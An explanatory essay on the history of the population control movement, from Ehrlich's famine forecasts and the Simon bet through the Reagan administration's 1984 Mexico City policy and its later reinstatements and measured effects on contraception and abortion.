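Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist who specialised in butterflies, wrote in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s whatever anyone did. He also expected the world's death rate to rise substantially. He proposed ending food aid to countries he considered beyond hope, including India and Egypt, and wanted population control in the United States, "by compulsion if voluntary methods fail".

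The forecast was wrong. Famines did occur, but the National Research Council's panel attributed the 1973–74 famine in Bangladesh mainly to labourers' loss of purchasing power and to speculative hoarding. By 1984, figures already showed that the population of developing countries had roughly doubled between the early 1950s and the early 1980s, while their annual death rate had fallen from 24.4 to 11.0 per 1,000 people and life expectancy had risen from 41 to almost 57 years. According to Reason's hostile 2026 obituary, *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died*, the undernourished share of people in developing countries fell from 37 per cent around 1970 to 8.2 per cent in 2024.

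Most demographers had made a much narrower claim, that rapid population growth slowed the rise of incomes in poor countries. They did not claim that population had a natural limit, did not consider the United States overpopulated and opposed legal limits on births. Kingsley Davis, who joined the board of Ehrlich's organisation Zero Population Growth, was the only prominent exception.

In his 1968 presidential address to the Population Association of America, Coale argued that the country should not campaign for fewer births. He pointed out that half as many Americans could still ruin their air and water if nobody restricted what they discharged. Frank Notestein said in 1970 that population control distracted people from attacking pollution directly.

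Ehrlich and the physicist John Holdren replied to Coale in an article republished by MAHB, an environmental network based at Stanford. They argued that the number of people affects how much damage each person does, so population and consumption are not separate causes. This was a reasonable point about pollution, but it did not support the famine forecast.

Demographers mostly kept their criticism of Ehrlich to their own meetings and letters. A 1970 Population Council memorandum described Zero Population Growth as a "cult" with little basis in science, but the Council did not attack it publicly. Merchant explains that demographers feared damaging the wider population movement, and that public alarm had helped them win support and money. Since the 1950s the Council had worked with groups that encouraged this alarm. Moore and Draper had founded one of them, the Population Crisis Committee,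 after Ravenholt asked for public pressure to increase USAID's population budget. In 1968 the committee ran a newspaper advertisement headlined "Have you ever been mugged?", one of several that blamed American crime and unrest on population growth.

The Council benefited from this arrangement as long as people believed the warnings. But when the famines did not come, few outsiders knew that its demographers had never predicted them. The economist Lant Pritchett included such false alarms among the reasons the cause lost standing, and remarked in *Swimming?* (2008), a set of slides on the movement's intellectual history, that there are only so many times one can cry wolf.

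### Simon's argument and the bet

The best-known opponent of this pessimism was the economist Julian Simon. In *The Ultimate Resource* (1981), whose title refers to human ingenuity, he argued that additional people eventually make a society richer. When population growth makes a material scarce, its price rises, which gives people a reason to look for new deposits, use less of the material and invent substitutes. Some of these solutions outlast the shortage and can leave everyone better off than if it had never happened. A larger population also has more people who may have useful ideas, bigger markets, and more users to share the cost of a road.

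Simon's argument works best for goods that somebody owns and sells, such as copper. Nobody pays for dirtying the air or felling trees in a forest that belongs to everyone, so prices don't rise as clean air and forests become scarce. The National Research Council's panel concluded that slower population growth would probably reduce damage to such common resources, at least over a decade or two. Timing is also a problem, because children need food and schooling for many years before they produce anything, and a poor government has to build schools long before it can benefit from their inventions.

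Simon also made a political argument. In *Population Growth, Economic Growth, Foreign Aid* (1987) he wrote that development planners had drawn the world's attention to population and away from economic freedom and markets, perhaps to avoid those subjects. His argument appealed to people who wanted less government, and the White House adopted a version of it in 1984.

In 1980 Simon challenged Ehrlich to a bet on the price of raw materials. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and on 29 September they bought $200 worth of each on paper. If the basket's price, adjusted for inflation, rose over ten years, Simon would pay the difference, and if it fell, Ehrlich would. In October 1990 Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07, as the basket had lost almost 58 per cent of its real value.

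The result is weaker evidence about scarcity than Simon's admirers have claimed. *Luck or Skill?* (Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski, 2009) repeated the bet for each of the 98 ten-year periods between 1900 and 2007. Ehrlich would have won 61 per cent of them, with an average gain of 10.5 per cent. The decade from 1980 was among the 15 worst for his side. But the periods overlap heavily, so they amount to only about ten independent tests. The paper also cites an earlier study in which Simon would have won five of the ten bets covering each decade of the century, as well as a single bet covering the whole century.

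Metal prices depend on recessions, cartels and speculation as well as scarcity, and even a perfect measure of scarcity would not have tested the demographers' claim about incomes in poor countries. The bet was still undecided in 1984, so its outcome cannot have contributed to the movement's defeat that year.

### The National Academy's two reports

Two reports from the US National Academy of Sciences, both supported by USAID, give a better guide to expert opinion. *Rapid Population Growth* (1971) found that rapid growth had seriously negative economic effects. The second report, which the Rockefeller Foundation also sponsored, came from the Academy's research arm, the National Research Council, in 1986. According to its preface, the Council found little support for "either the most alarmist or the most complacent views".

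The difference shows in how each report calculated the benefit of a lower birth rate. The 1971 report considered a fall from 40 to 30 births per 1,000 people, which slows population growth by one percentage point a year. It estimated that income per person would then grow about a third faster, doubling in 18 years instead of a little over 25. That gain is roughly one percentage point a year, which is what one gets by assuming that total output grows just as fast with fewer people.

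The 1986 authors took into account that fewer births eventually mean fewer workers. They assumed that a labour force 1 per cent smaller would produce 0.5 per cent less. On that basis, slowing population growth by one percentage point adds only half a point a year to the growth of income per person. After 30 years, income per person is 16 per cent higher than it would have been. They called this a substantial gain, but nowhere near enough to make a typical poor country rich. They noted that the model left out some effects that could make the gain larger or smaller, such as the benefits of a healthier and better-educated workforce.

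Researchers also found little evidence that a country's savings depend on how fast its population grows or how many children it has. This undermined Coale and Hoover's 1958 study of India, which had assumed that smaller families would save more. The National Research Council pointed out that even the 1971 report had acknowledged that income per person did not, on average, grow more slowly in countries with faster population growth. Such a comparison cannot show whether population growth affects income growth, but it should have made advocates more careful.

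Even so, the 1986 report concluded, contrary to Simon, that slower population growth would benefit most developing countries. It supported family planning programmes, partly because they help people have the number of children they want, which is a reason that holds whatever effect population growth has on the economy.

In *The Population Debate in Historical Perspective*, Kelley doubted that economists who studied population had changed their minds very much between the two reports. He attributed the apparent shift mainly to the growing influence of economists relative to demographers and biologists. He described the effect of the 1986 report as profound, but *Can There Be Too Much Human Capital?* says that it was ignored apart from a few scholarly reviews. Both may be right if specialists read the report closely and hardly anyone else did.

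The report appeared two years after the Mexico City conference, and Kelley dated the general change in thinking to about 1985. Economists had therefore not rejected the movement's economic argument before the Reagan administration did. But by 1984 Simon was a prominent critic of the argument, and its defenders still relied on Coale and Hoover's model.

### More support abroad, more opposition at home

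Although the movement was losing support in some places, 123 countries promoted family planning by 1984, including many whose delegates had opposed the American proposals at Bucharest. These governments and their citizens also paid for most of it. Spending on family planning programmes in developing countries was less than $2 billion in 1982, and foreign aid supplied about $330 million of that.

Birth rates fell considerably during the 1970s in Mexico, Indonesia and Thailand as their national programmes expanded. But in developing countries outside China, population was still growing by 2.4 per cent a year in the early 1980s, only slightly less than the 2.5 per cent of the late 1960s. The World Bank warned in 1984 that some countries might not develop at all unless their population growth slowed soon.

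In the United States, opponents of abortion had been organising since the Supreme Court established a constitutional right to abortion in 1973, and many of them backed Ronald Reagan for president in 1980. They could cite China as an example of where population programmes might lead, and Simon's book gave them an economic argument to add to their moral one. The population control movement's new supporters were mostly ministers and officials in Asia, Africa and Latin America, who could not vote in American elections.

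## How the Reagan administration reversed US policy in 1984

In a message dated 30 May 1984, President Reagan told the coming UN conference in Mexico City that voluntary population programmes could make "an important contribution to economic and social development". The same day, his National Security Council staff sent the State Department a draft of the position the American delegation would present there. The draft, written in the White House Office of Policy Development, called the idea that more people meant less economic growth "absurd on its face".

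The message matched what Reagan had been saying since he took office. In *Memorandum From the Deputy Secretary of State (Dam)* (1984), Kenneth Dam listed similar statements from summits in 1981 and 1982 and from a 1983 message. Around April 1983, in *Memorandum From Michael A. Guhin of the National Security Council Staff*, Michael Guhin proposed a presidential directive confirming support for population aid, provided the aid excluded abortion and coercion. William Clark, the national security adviser, asked for more study instead of approving or rejecting the idea, and wanted to send the proposal to "Buckley who began exercise". James Buckley, a former senator from New York who opposed abortion, had held senior posts at the State Department. Clark's note suggests that Buckley had prompted a review of the aid well before the election year.

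### The White House draft

The Reagan Library's *United Nations Population, Aid, Abortion (5)*, a folder from the files of Reagan's policy adviser John Svahn, contains the draft of 30 May and the replies to it. The drafters accepted that the world's population could not grow exponentially forever. But they held that growth was neutral in itself, and that economic policy and other conditions determined whether it was an asset or a problem. They counted it as a success that medicine and emergency relief had reduced deaths in poor countries.

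They believed two mistakes had turned this success into a crisis. First, governments in poor countries had fixed farm prices, imposed heavy taxes and taken economic decisions away from ordinary people. This kept families poor and so delayed the fall in birth rates, because families tend to have fewer children as they become better off. Second, people in rich countries had given in to "pseudo-scientific pessimism" and promoted population control when poor countries needed freer markets. Much of this argument resembled Julian Simon's economics.

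Only one paragraph, near the end, dealt with abortion. Existing rules barred the use of American money for abortions. The drafters also wanted to refuse money to family planning programmes funded by governments or private organisations that "advocate abortion as an instrument of population control".

In a New York Times story of 18 June, preserved in the CIA's *Population Policies* (1984), a senior White House official said that James Baker, the president's chief of staff, was a major force behind the change. The official said that the State Department and other agencies had followed the population lobby's views for too long, and that Baker wanted the White House to take control of the policy. The movement's allies worked mainly in those agencies and in Congress, so the Office of Policy Development could write a new position without them.

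### What State and USAID objected to

Dam warned Secretary of State George Shultz that the draft in effect made population growth "irrelevant to development". He expected it to offend allies, friendly governments in poor countries, and members of Congress whose votes the administration needed on foreign aid. He also thought the process was moving too fast, since the Office of Policy Development planned to get Reagan's approval the following week for the paper and a delegation that agreed with it. Dam asked Shultz to speak to Robert McFarlane, Clark's successor, so that the president would not be "blindsided".

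The State Department's alternative draft appealed to Reagan's anti-communism. The draft described crowded cities, migration, ethnic tension and growing numbers of unemployed young men, all of which communist and extremist movements could exploit. It also warned that if voluntary programmes came too late, "desperate governments" might resort to coercion. Most large developing countries had by then adopted the position that Americans had urged on them for 20 years, so the department thought the delegation "need not be out front" in Mexico City.

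Peter McPherson, the administrator of USAID, tried to show that the agency's existing programme suited a conservative government. In his reply of 13 June he emphasised the sale of cheap contraceptives through ordinary shops, on which the agency was spending about $25 million a year. In Bangladesh more than 50,000 outlets sold subsidised condoms and pills. Spending on natural family planning, which relies on tracking a woman's fertile days and which many Catholics accept, had risen tenfold under Reagan. McPherson's paper aimed to raise the share of people in developing countries who could get acceptable contraception from 40 to 80 per cent, without setting a target for population size.

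USAID also objected to punishing organisations for their advocacy rather than their actions, and expected that doing so would cause needless controversy. It advised the White House to settle for a recommendation the conference was already considering, to help women avoid abortions. Most of the participating countries allowed abortion in some circumstances, so the conference was unlikely to condemn it explicitly.

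In an unsigned note, someone at the White House dismissed McPherson's paper as "little more than a justification for substantially increased funding", but was willing to borrow its passages on shops and natural family planning.

The dispute was about rapid population growth in poor countries, and hardly anybody objected to the word "neutral" for population growth in general. The State Department agreed that growth was not bad in itself, and USAID agreed that it was not "evil". A critique from the Alan Guttmacher Institute, a research organisation that supported family planning, also agreed. But the institute pointed out that the world's population had taken a century, from 1830 to 1930, to grow from one billion to two, and would now add another billion in 16 years, nine-tenths of it in developing countries. It said these countries had much less time and capital than Europe had had to become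 prosperous enough for birth rates to fall.

### The lobby turns to Congress

State Department officials quickly leaked the draft to the population lobby. The columnists Rowland Evans and Robert Novak, who sided with the White House, described what followed. On 6 June two former senators, the Republican Robert Taft Jr. and the Democrat Joseph Tydings, wrote to members of Congress to attack the draft's "know-nothing" philosophy. Taft also circulated a sample letter to Shultz. The chairmen of the Senate's foreign relations and appropriations committees sent it word for word, and the foreign relations committee copied its language into a report on the aid bill.

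The movement could therefore still reach powerful people in June 1984, but the president could make the change without Congress. Legislators could have blocked it with a new law, but according to the Times they were reluctant to debate abortion again in an election year.

The CIA kept out of the dispute. Its director, William Casey, told his deputies that their proposed article on the consequences of rapid population growth would be "an inappropriate intervention" and that the basic facts were already well known.

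### From the draft to the final statement

White House staff revised the abortion paragraph in June. They replaced "advocate" with "perform or promote", partly to reduce free-speech objections under the First Amendment. This partly met USAID's complaint, although an organisation could still lose money for what it said. They also deleted "directly or indirectly" and stopped applying the ban to governments, which could instead keep American money in a separate account.

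The Ronald Reagan Presidential Library has the statement of 13 July, which differed from the first draft in several ways.

| Subject | Draft of 30 May | Statement of 13 July |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of population growth on the economy | "not a negative one" | "not necessarily a negative one" |
| Private organisations | No money for programmes funded by those that advocate abortion as population control | No money for foreign organisations that perform or actively promote abortion as family planning |
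| Governments that support abortion | No money for family planning programmes funded by those that advocate it | Money in separate accounts that cannot pay for abortion |
| UNFPA | Not named | Must give assurances on abortion and coercion, or its money goes elsewhere |
| Coercion | Rejected in general terms | No family planning money for nations that use "forcible coercion" |

The White House also added long passages from the State Department's paper, which made the statement inconsistent. Its opening pages said that population control had "not worked" because it treated a symptom. Some pages later, it said that population aid helped countries slow their population growth and so raised saving and investment, as Coale and Hoover had claimed in 1958.

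But the editors weakened what they borrowed. They changed population aid from "one essential ingredient" of development policy to "an ingredient". They dropped a call for spending to match the growing size of the problem. They also removed the observation that even developing countries with fairly free markets had found population programmes important, which was awkward for anyone arguing that markets would solve the problem.

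### Buckley's conditions and the delegation

Anti-abortion groups had wanted one of their own to lead the delegation, and the White House told them it would be Buckley. According to Dam, Buckley had read the May draft, liked it and agreed to go on that basis. By July he was running Radio Free Europe and Radio Liberty, the American-funded broadcasters in Munich. On 12 July his secretary dictated a message from him to Baker by telephone, asking for two changes and for "an appropriate delegation and staffing". The first change would require UNFPA to give assurances that it neither engaged in nor funded abortion or coercion. The second would require the United States to refuse family planning money to any nation that used coercion. Both were in the next day's text, but someone had narrowed the second by inserting "forcible" before "coercion".

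Richard Benedick, the State Department's coordinator of population affairs, had suggested a very different team, which included Taft, two Democrats who opposed Reagan and a Republican congressman who supported population programmes. The White House sent its own selections to the State Department on 13 July. A marked-up copy, in the *Population Control* folder of the presidential counsellor Edwin Meese's files at the Reagan Library, lists Buckley as chairman and Alan Keyes, an American representative at the UN, as his deputy, and includes no members of Congress. One of the alternates was to be either Ben Wattenberg, a writer at the American Enterprise Institute, or Bill Draper, the president of the Export-Import Bank and son of the general who had founded the Population Crisis Committee.

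The list also included the economist Jacqueline Kasun. She sat on the national advisory board of American Life Lobby, an anti-abortion group that had written to Baker on 28 June to support the draft. The selections were not final, but they show how close the anti-abortion movement had come to the official delegation.

When the White House announced the delegates on 23 July, two weeks before the conference, it left out Benedick, the government's most experienced population official. He recounted in *Information Memorandum From Richard Benedick* that he then withdrew from the preparations. The State Department's *Preface* to its published records of the episode says that he later asked for a transfer, and concludes that most of the White House plan became policy after "intense bureaucratic infighting".

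### What each argument removed

The statement's two main arguments did not depend on each other. Someone could think population growth harmless and see no reason to cut off funding to clinics that performed abortions, or oppose abortion and want to spend more on contraception to slow growth. USAID took the second position when it called family planning a humane alternative to abortion.

The claim that population growth was neutral undermined the reason for the aid. If growth did no harm in itself, the US government could no longer count on a lower national birth rate being a benefit. The remaining reasons concerned individual families. In Turkey, Peru and Nepal, for example, a child born less than two years after a sibling was twice as likely to die before age five as one born at least four years after. Using contraception to space births can prevent such deaths whether or not it slows population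 growth. The population control movement had used these arguments for family planning mostly to support its larger aim.

The administration used the argument against abortion to cut off some recipients of US population aid. The drafters based this argument on the UN's 1959 Declaration of the Rights of the Child, which refers to legal protection for children before as well as after birth. They overstated the declaration's force when they called this protection an "obligation". A General Assembly declaration is not a treaty, and most of the countries that would meet in Mexico City permitted some abortions.

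IPPF was the best-known organisation at risk. USAID gave it about $11 million a year, and it made grants to affiliates in 90 countries, some of which supported abortion. Because IPPF put this money into its general funds, White House briefing notes called it impossible to trace. Staff of the Population Crisis Committee estimated that the new policy would cost population programmes $100 million of about $240 million in American aid. They were judging the May draft, which also covered governments, so their figure was probably too high for the final version.

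The aid itself continued, and Congress had been increasing it, although the neutrality argument would have justified cuts. According to the Heritage Foundation's *The United Nations' Flawed Population Policy*, American spending on the aid had risen in the previous two years from slightly more than $200 million to about $250 million, and the House had authorised more than $300 million for 1985.

### The conference

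The conference opened on 6 August and lasted nine days. Most developing countries now had family planning programmes, and their governments had come to ask for more money. At Bucharest the United States had pressed reluctant governments to adopt population goals. Governments had since accepted much of the American case, but in Mexico City Buckley told them they were overlooking the importance of free markets.

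Few agreed with him. The Vatican shared his opposition to abortion but also opposed contraception, which the United States was still paying for. govinfo's *Birth Control*, an index to the Congressional Record for 1984, lists articles about the conference such as "World Bank Opposes U.S. Stress on Growth in Population Debate" and "U.S. Foresees Defeat on Population Policy". The conference called for much more spending on family planning, and the American government reaffirmed its support for voluntary programmes.

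Buckley's delegation did better on abortion than USAID had predicted. The Los Angeles Times reported ten years later that the delegation had helped to draft language "specifically excluding abortion as a family-planning tool". Governments did not condemn abortion outright, and the recommendation did not oblige them to change their laws. But they agreed to a stronger text than the one McPherson had advised the White House to accept.

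The delegation also had to settle what to do about UNFPA. The United States had withheld $19 million, about half of its annual contribution to the fund, while it waited for assurances about abortion and coercion. White House officials had expected these, because UNFPA had already told USAID that it supported neither. The fund gave the assurances and the administration agreed to pay, so UNFPA kept its largest government donor through 1984. It later lost American money over its work in China. Even in 1986, when $25 million was withheld from UNFPA, USAID set aside $239 million for other population programmes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Denies $25 Million to U.N. Fund Over China Family Planning*.

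An argument about Israel took up part of the conference. At a preparatory meeting in March, Senegal had proposed a recommendation on settlements in occupied territory. Benedick, who led the American delegation there, let it pass because it did not name Israel and he feared an objection would provoke a harsher text. In Mexico City, the recommendation led to an open dispute and a vote. On the last day, Buckley blamed the dispute on "a misjudgment on the part of our representative". Benedick replied in his memorandum that the charge was groundless and that he knew of no other American ambassador who had publicly criticised a colleague before an international meeting.

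### Support without votes

Most Americans told pollsters they favoured helping poor countries with family planning. But the aid was a tiny part of the federal budget and went to people abroad, and few Americans chose a president because of it. People who opposed abortion often did vote based on abortion, and they had national organisations and local churches that could tell them what a candidate had done.

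Suppose that 70 voters in 100 approve of population aid, but only one of them would change their vote over it. Another ten want a rule against funding abortion groups, and four of them would stay home without it. A president trying to win votes would adopt the rule, because it would keep four votes and lose at most one, even though far more people approve of the aid than want the rule.

Evans and Novak wrote that dropping the draft would alienate Protestant fundamentalists and Catholic working-class families whose support Reagan needed in November. The White House official who spoke to the Times also feared "political damage" if official policy did not match Reagan's personal views on abortion. The population lobby had former senators and committee chairmen on its side, but it could not name a group of voters who would desert the president over foreign aid.

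Reagan won 49 of the 50 states that November and would presumably have been re-elected whatever his delegation said in Mexico City, so the electoral danger may have been small. But his advisers did not know this in June, and the change was politically easy. It needed no new spending and no vote in Congress, and the people it most directly affected were foreigners.

### Why the reversal came in 1984

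Abortion politics best explains why the reversal came in 1984. Organised opponents of abortion had backed Reagan in 1980, he faced re-election, and a UN conference required his government to state a position. Some of his aides told the Times that election-year politics was part of the motive. The successive drafts support this explanation. Over six weeks the White House compromised on economics, adding "not necessarily" and accepting whole passages from the State Department, but kept its ban on private organisations involved in abortion. It relaxed the ban for governments, even though anti-abortion groups cared about that too, so diplomacy also had some influence.

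This explanation has weaknesses. Much of the Times story came from an anonymous official who had an interest in making the president look firm. Clark's 1983 note shows that Buckley had been examining the subject before the election approached. The Office of Policy Development also wrote eight pages, mostly about markets, when a single paragraph could have satisfied anti-abortion voters.

Free-market economics explains those pages. The drafters quoted the administration's response to *Global 2000*, a Carter-era report on resources and the environment. In 1981, Reagan's officials had rejected the report's call for more government control. The drafters probably believed what they wrote. But the administration had held these views for three years while praising population programmes and accepting larger budgets for them, so economics cannot explain why policy changed in 1984. Free-market conservatives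 also disagreed about policy. The Heritage Foundation thought most family planning aid was wasteful because couples in poor countries wanted four to six children, yet it praised Singapore and South Korea for using incentives to promote small families.

The movement's earlier decline is a third possible cause. First Things' *What Really Happened at Cairo* called Mexico City an "ideological defeat for the population controllers" and attributed it partly to attention to China's abuses. But the May draft did not mention China and rejected coercion only in general terms; the specific conditions were added during the revisions. The quarrel at Bucharest, India's Emergency and Ford's withdrawal had all happened by about 1981, and Reagan kept supporting population aid for several years afterwards. These setbacks weakened the movement but did not cause the US government to abandon it.

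They may still have made it harder to defend. Even the State Department's draft included the phrase "people are the ultimate resource", an echo of the title of Simon's book, which suggests that the movement's allies felt they had to use their opponents' language. The movement's more lasting weakness was that it had lacked organised voters since it began in the 1950s. With such voters, it might have made the reversal politically harder for Reagan. But it might have lost anyway, because Reagan himself opposed abortion and the anti-abortion movement was already part of his coalition.

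## How the funding restrictions worked and what they changed

USAID began applying the Mexico City policy on 1 January 1985. It added standard clauses to each new grant agreement, so organisations became subject to the rule only when their existing agreement ran out and they needed another.

### What organisations had to sign

The Congressional Research Service's *International Family Planning* (2001), a history written for members of Congress, describes the procedure. A foreign private organisation that wanted population assistance had to certify in writing that it did not perform or actively promote abortion as a method of family planning, and would not do so during the grant. It also had to promise not to fund any other organisation that did. Many foreign groups received their American money through an American charity, which had to obtain a certificate from each of them and stop paying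 any that broke its promise.

The American charities made no such promise about their own work, and could still perform or promote abortions with money from other sources. The policy's critics said government lawyers had warned that courts would almost certainly strike down a stricter condition on American organisations for violating free speech. Foreign governments did not have to certify anything either, provided they kept American money in a separate account. Officials said withholding aid from governments might look like an attempt to change another country's laws.

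USAID's 2001 guidelines, which restored the original requirements, defined "promote" broadly. An organisation promoted abortion if its counsellors told women that abortion was an available option, or if it lobbied a government to legalise abortion or keep it legal. Abortions to protect a woman's physical or mental health counted as family planning, so the ban covered them. The guidelines made exceptions for rape, incest and danger to the woman's life. Clinics could treat injuries from any abortion, and counsellors could answer questions from a pregnant woman who had already decided to have a legal one.

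The rule affected other donors' money because the promise covered everything an organisation did, whoever paid for it. Supporters could defend this on the ground that money is interchangeable. If the United States buys a clinic's contraceptives, the clinic can spend what it saves on abortions, even if it keeps separate accounts. That reasoning applies equally to health ministries, which the rule allowed to use separate accounts.

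### The Helms and Kemp-Kasten amendments

The Helms amendment of 1973 bars the use of American aid to pay for abortion as a method of family planning, or to persuade or force anyone to have one. It applies only to American money, so before the Mexico City policy a clinic with a USAID grant could still perform abortions with other donors' money.

The Kemp-Kasten amendment of 1985 bars aid to organisations that the president finds to support coercive abortion or involuntary sterilisation. It does not require any certification. UNFPA lost funding after 1984 because of the dispute over coercion in China, not because of the Mexico City policy.

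Both amendments remain in force whichever party holds the White House, although the president decides which organizations Kemp-Kasten bars from funding. The Mexico City policy has nearly always rested on presidential orders alone, so a new president can end it with a memorandum.

### A clinic network's choice

A hypothetical network of clinics abroad has a budget of $4 million a year, with $1 million from USAID and the rest from other donors. The network spends $40,000, one per cent of its budget, on referring women for legal abortions, and a Danish charity pays for that work.

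If the network signs, it must end the referrals even though no American money supports them. At worst, the Danish charity then withdraws its $40,000, leaving the network with $3.96 million. If the network refuses, it keeps the referrals but loses $1 million. Refusing makes financial sense only if the money other donors would add to replace the American grant, plus any further money they would withdraw if the network signed, comes to at least $960,000, nearly a third of what they now give.

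Signing also meant that the network's doctors could no longer tell most patients that abortion was a legal option, and that its director could not campaign to keep it legal. But refusing would harm many more patients, because the American money pays for contraception and other care unrelated to abortion. An organisation that refused on principle might therefore have to close clinics that had prevented unwanted pregnancies.

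### Signatures, lawsuits and caution

Most organisations signed, many of them under protest. In 1991 Congressman Chris Smith, citing USAID, said that about 400 foreign organisations had signed, including 44 affiliates of the International Planned Parenthood Federation. IPPF's London headquarters refused and lost its grant. Nobody knows how many others refused, because the American charities collected the certificates and USAID often did not hear of refusals. When a House committee asked USAID's administrator, Peter McPherson, in 1986, he could name only one other, a Brazilian group.

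Opponents challenged the policy in three lawsuits and had lost them all by September 1990. One plaintiff, the Population Council, had signed the clauses and kept receiving grants while it sued. The Planned Parenthood Federation of America gained more from its suit. Its overseas division had not signed, but the division's existing agreement ran until the end of 1987, and an appeals court then ordered USAID to negotiate a new one without the clauses while the case continued. The division received between $4.7 million and $9.4 million a year until the court ruled against it, so the suit delayed the loss of funding but did not change the policy.

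Congress did not overturn the policy either. In 1985 the House voted by 234 to 189 to let the president deny aid to organisations because of the kind of family planning they promoted. The Senate passed a provision that would have undermined the policy, and the two chambers compromised by leaving the subject out of the final law. Both chambers backed provisions against the policy in 1991, but President George H. W. Bush threatened a veto and the House rejected the final version of the bill.

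USAID had special powers to inspect foreign organisations' records but rarely used them. In 1990 a study it commissioned found that the organisations examined had fully complied. In Bangladesh, Brazil, Kenya, Pakistan and Turkey, some managers had gone further than the rule required. Some had misunderstood it, but more often they were deliberately cautious because they feared losing the grant over an accidental breach. Critics said some groups had stopped collecting data on abortion or using medical textbooks that discussed it, though the rule prohibited neither. The study concluded that such caution had done little harm to most projects, especially where abortion was illegal.

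### Where the money went

The administration had promised to redirect any money it withheld to other family planning programmes. The first two figures below are the Heritage Foundation's estimates from 1984, and the rest come from the Congressional Research Service.

| Fiscal year | US population assistance |
|---|---|
| About 1982 | Slightly over $200 million |
| 1984 | About $250 million |
| 1985 | $290 million |
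| 1986 | $250 million |
| 1987 | $235 million |
| 1993 | $350 million |

(Elkind's total of $354.3 million for 1980 is so much higher than the figure for 1982 that it probably counts more kinds of spending.)

The total rose in the rule's first year and then fell for two years. After inflation, the 1987 budget was about 14 per cent smaller than the 1984 budget. The rule was probably not the main reason, because Congress was cutting foreign aid generally to reduce the deficit, and in 1987 it also tripled spending on child survival, to $75 million. Population assistance received 16.3 per cent of USAID's development spending in 1986, about the same share as in the early 1980s. Because of inflation, $350 million in 1993 was worth roughly as much as $250 million in 1984.

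In 1985 USAID withheld $11.5 million from IPPF and $10 million from UNFPA. Some of this money probably went to organisations that had accepted the restrictions or did not yet have to. The Pathfinder Fund, an American family planning charity, received $12 million that year instead of the planned $7 million, and the Population Council received $5.8 million instead of $3.4 million. USAID also spent $10.8 million on three projects it had not planned to fund, including one on natural family planning.

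But Congress had given the agency $40 million more than it requested that year, so some of these increases would have happened anyway. USAID officials later insisted that they had spent all the withheld money on family planning, but could not produce the documents to prove it. Critics also argued that the rule excluded the most experienced organisations, and that a new contractor could not easily replace IPPF's network of national associations.

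### Removal and return, 1993 to 2026

President Clinton lifted the rule on 22 January 1993, two days after taking office. Congress imposed a modified version for fiscal year 2000 only, in a deal over America's debt to the UN. KFF notes that Clinton used a partial waiver, which forced him to move $12.5 million from family planning to maternal and child health.

George W. Bush restored the rule on his third day in office in 2001. When senators tried to overturn it under a law that lets Congress reject agencies' regulations, Bush reissued the order as a presidential memorandum so that the law would not apply to it. Barack Obama lifted the rule in January 2009, Donald Trump restored it in January 2017 and Joe Biden lifted it in January 2021. Trump restored it again on 24 January 2025.

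The amount of aid it covers has grown enormously, as figures from KFF (2026) show.

| Period in force | Aid covered | Amount a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1985–1993 | Family planning | $300–500 million |
| 2001–2009 | Family planning | $400–600 million |
| 2017–2021 | Most global health aid | $7.3 billion |
| From 2026 | Most non-military foreign aid | $39.8 billion |

KFF's range for the first period is higher than the Congressional Research Service's totals for 1986 and 1987, so the two probably define the aid differently. The last figure is what the government committed in 2024, before the Trump administration cut foreign aid, so the rule may now cover much less money.

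The first Trump administration extended the rule to cover work on HIV, malaria, nutrition and other subjects. In 2019 USAID also explained that organisations that had signed could not give money from any donor, for any purpose, to a foreign group that provided or promoted abortion. They could not, for example, use a Dutch grant to buy mosquito nets for such a group. Refusals were still rare. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, counted 54 refusals, worth $153 million, between May 2017 and September 2018, when the rule applied to more than 1,300 projects.

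The second Trump administration published three new rules on 27 January 2026, and they took effect a month later. They cover American charities, international organisations and, where the State Department chooses, foreign governments. As well as abortion, they restrict work on diversity and what the administration calls gender ideology. A counsellor may no longer tell a woman who has decided to have a legal abortion where to get one safely. American organisations may not provide abortions abroad with any funds, but they may still promote abortion with their own money if they keep that work physically and financially separate from their aid projects.

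C-Fam, an organisation that opposes abortion and monitors UN policy, argued that the earlier exemptions had let American funds keep reaching groups involved in abortion, and that the new rules ended this. KFF's *The Trump Administration’s Latest Expansion of the Mexico City Policy* (2026) counted 2,562 organisations and governments that had received aid directly in 2024 and would now have to decide whether to accept the terms. More than four-fifths of them had never been subject to the rule. KFF expected opponents to challenge parts of it in court.

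The administration had already frozen foreign aid in January 2025. Later that year it dissolved USAID, which had run the family planning programme since the 1960s, and moved most of the agency's remaining programmes to the State Department. The freeze had a waiver for life-saving aid, but it excluded family planning. By one estimate, the administration ended more than 90 per cent of USAID's awards for family planning and reproductive health.

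### Effects on contraception and abortion

Researchers cannot run an experiment on the rule, so most have compared countries that depended heavily on American family planning aid with countries that received little. For example, if contraceptive use rose by five percentage points in the low-aid countries after the rule returned, but by only two in the heavily dependent ones, researchers would attribute the three-point difference to the rule, assuming that use would otherwise have risen equally in both groups.

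*United States aid policy and induced abortion in sub-Saharan Africa* (Bendavid, Avila and Miller, 2011) applied this method to surveys of 261,116 women in 20 countries. After Bush restored the rule, the odds that a woman reported an abortion rose 2.55 times as much in the heavily dependent countries as in the others. Contraceptive use fell there relative to the other countries.

A larger study covered nearly 750,000 women in 26 African countries from 1995 to 2014, a period that included years after Obama lifted the rule. *How US government restrictions on foreign aid for abortion services backfired*, by Brooks, Bendavid and Miller, summarises the results. While the rule was in force, contraceptive use in heavily dependent countries was 14 per cent lower relative to the others, pregnancies were 12 per cent higher and abortions 40 per cent higher. These differences reversed after 2009. The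 researchers' explanation is that organisations that refused to sign were also major suppliers of contraceptives, and had to cut those services when they lost American money.

Women often do not report abortions, and the surveys cannot always distinguish them from miscarriages. Brooks and colleagues argued that these errors could produce their result only if reporting changed each time the rule did, and changed more in dependent countries. Any other explanation would have to fit the same pattern, and they thought it unlikely that one would.

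The size of the aid budget might pass that test, because it also varies with the president's party and matters most to dependent countries, but it is unlikely to explain much of the rise in abortions if one estimate is correct. *The impacts of the global gag rule on global health* (Mavodza, Goldman and Cooper, 2019) summarises a working paper that found family planning aid was only 3 to 6 per cent lower in the Bush years than it would otherwise have been. However, the two African studies share two authors, a method and a data source, so they do not independently confirm each other.

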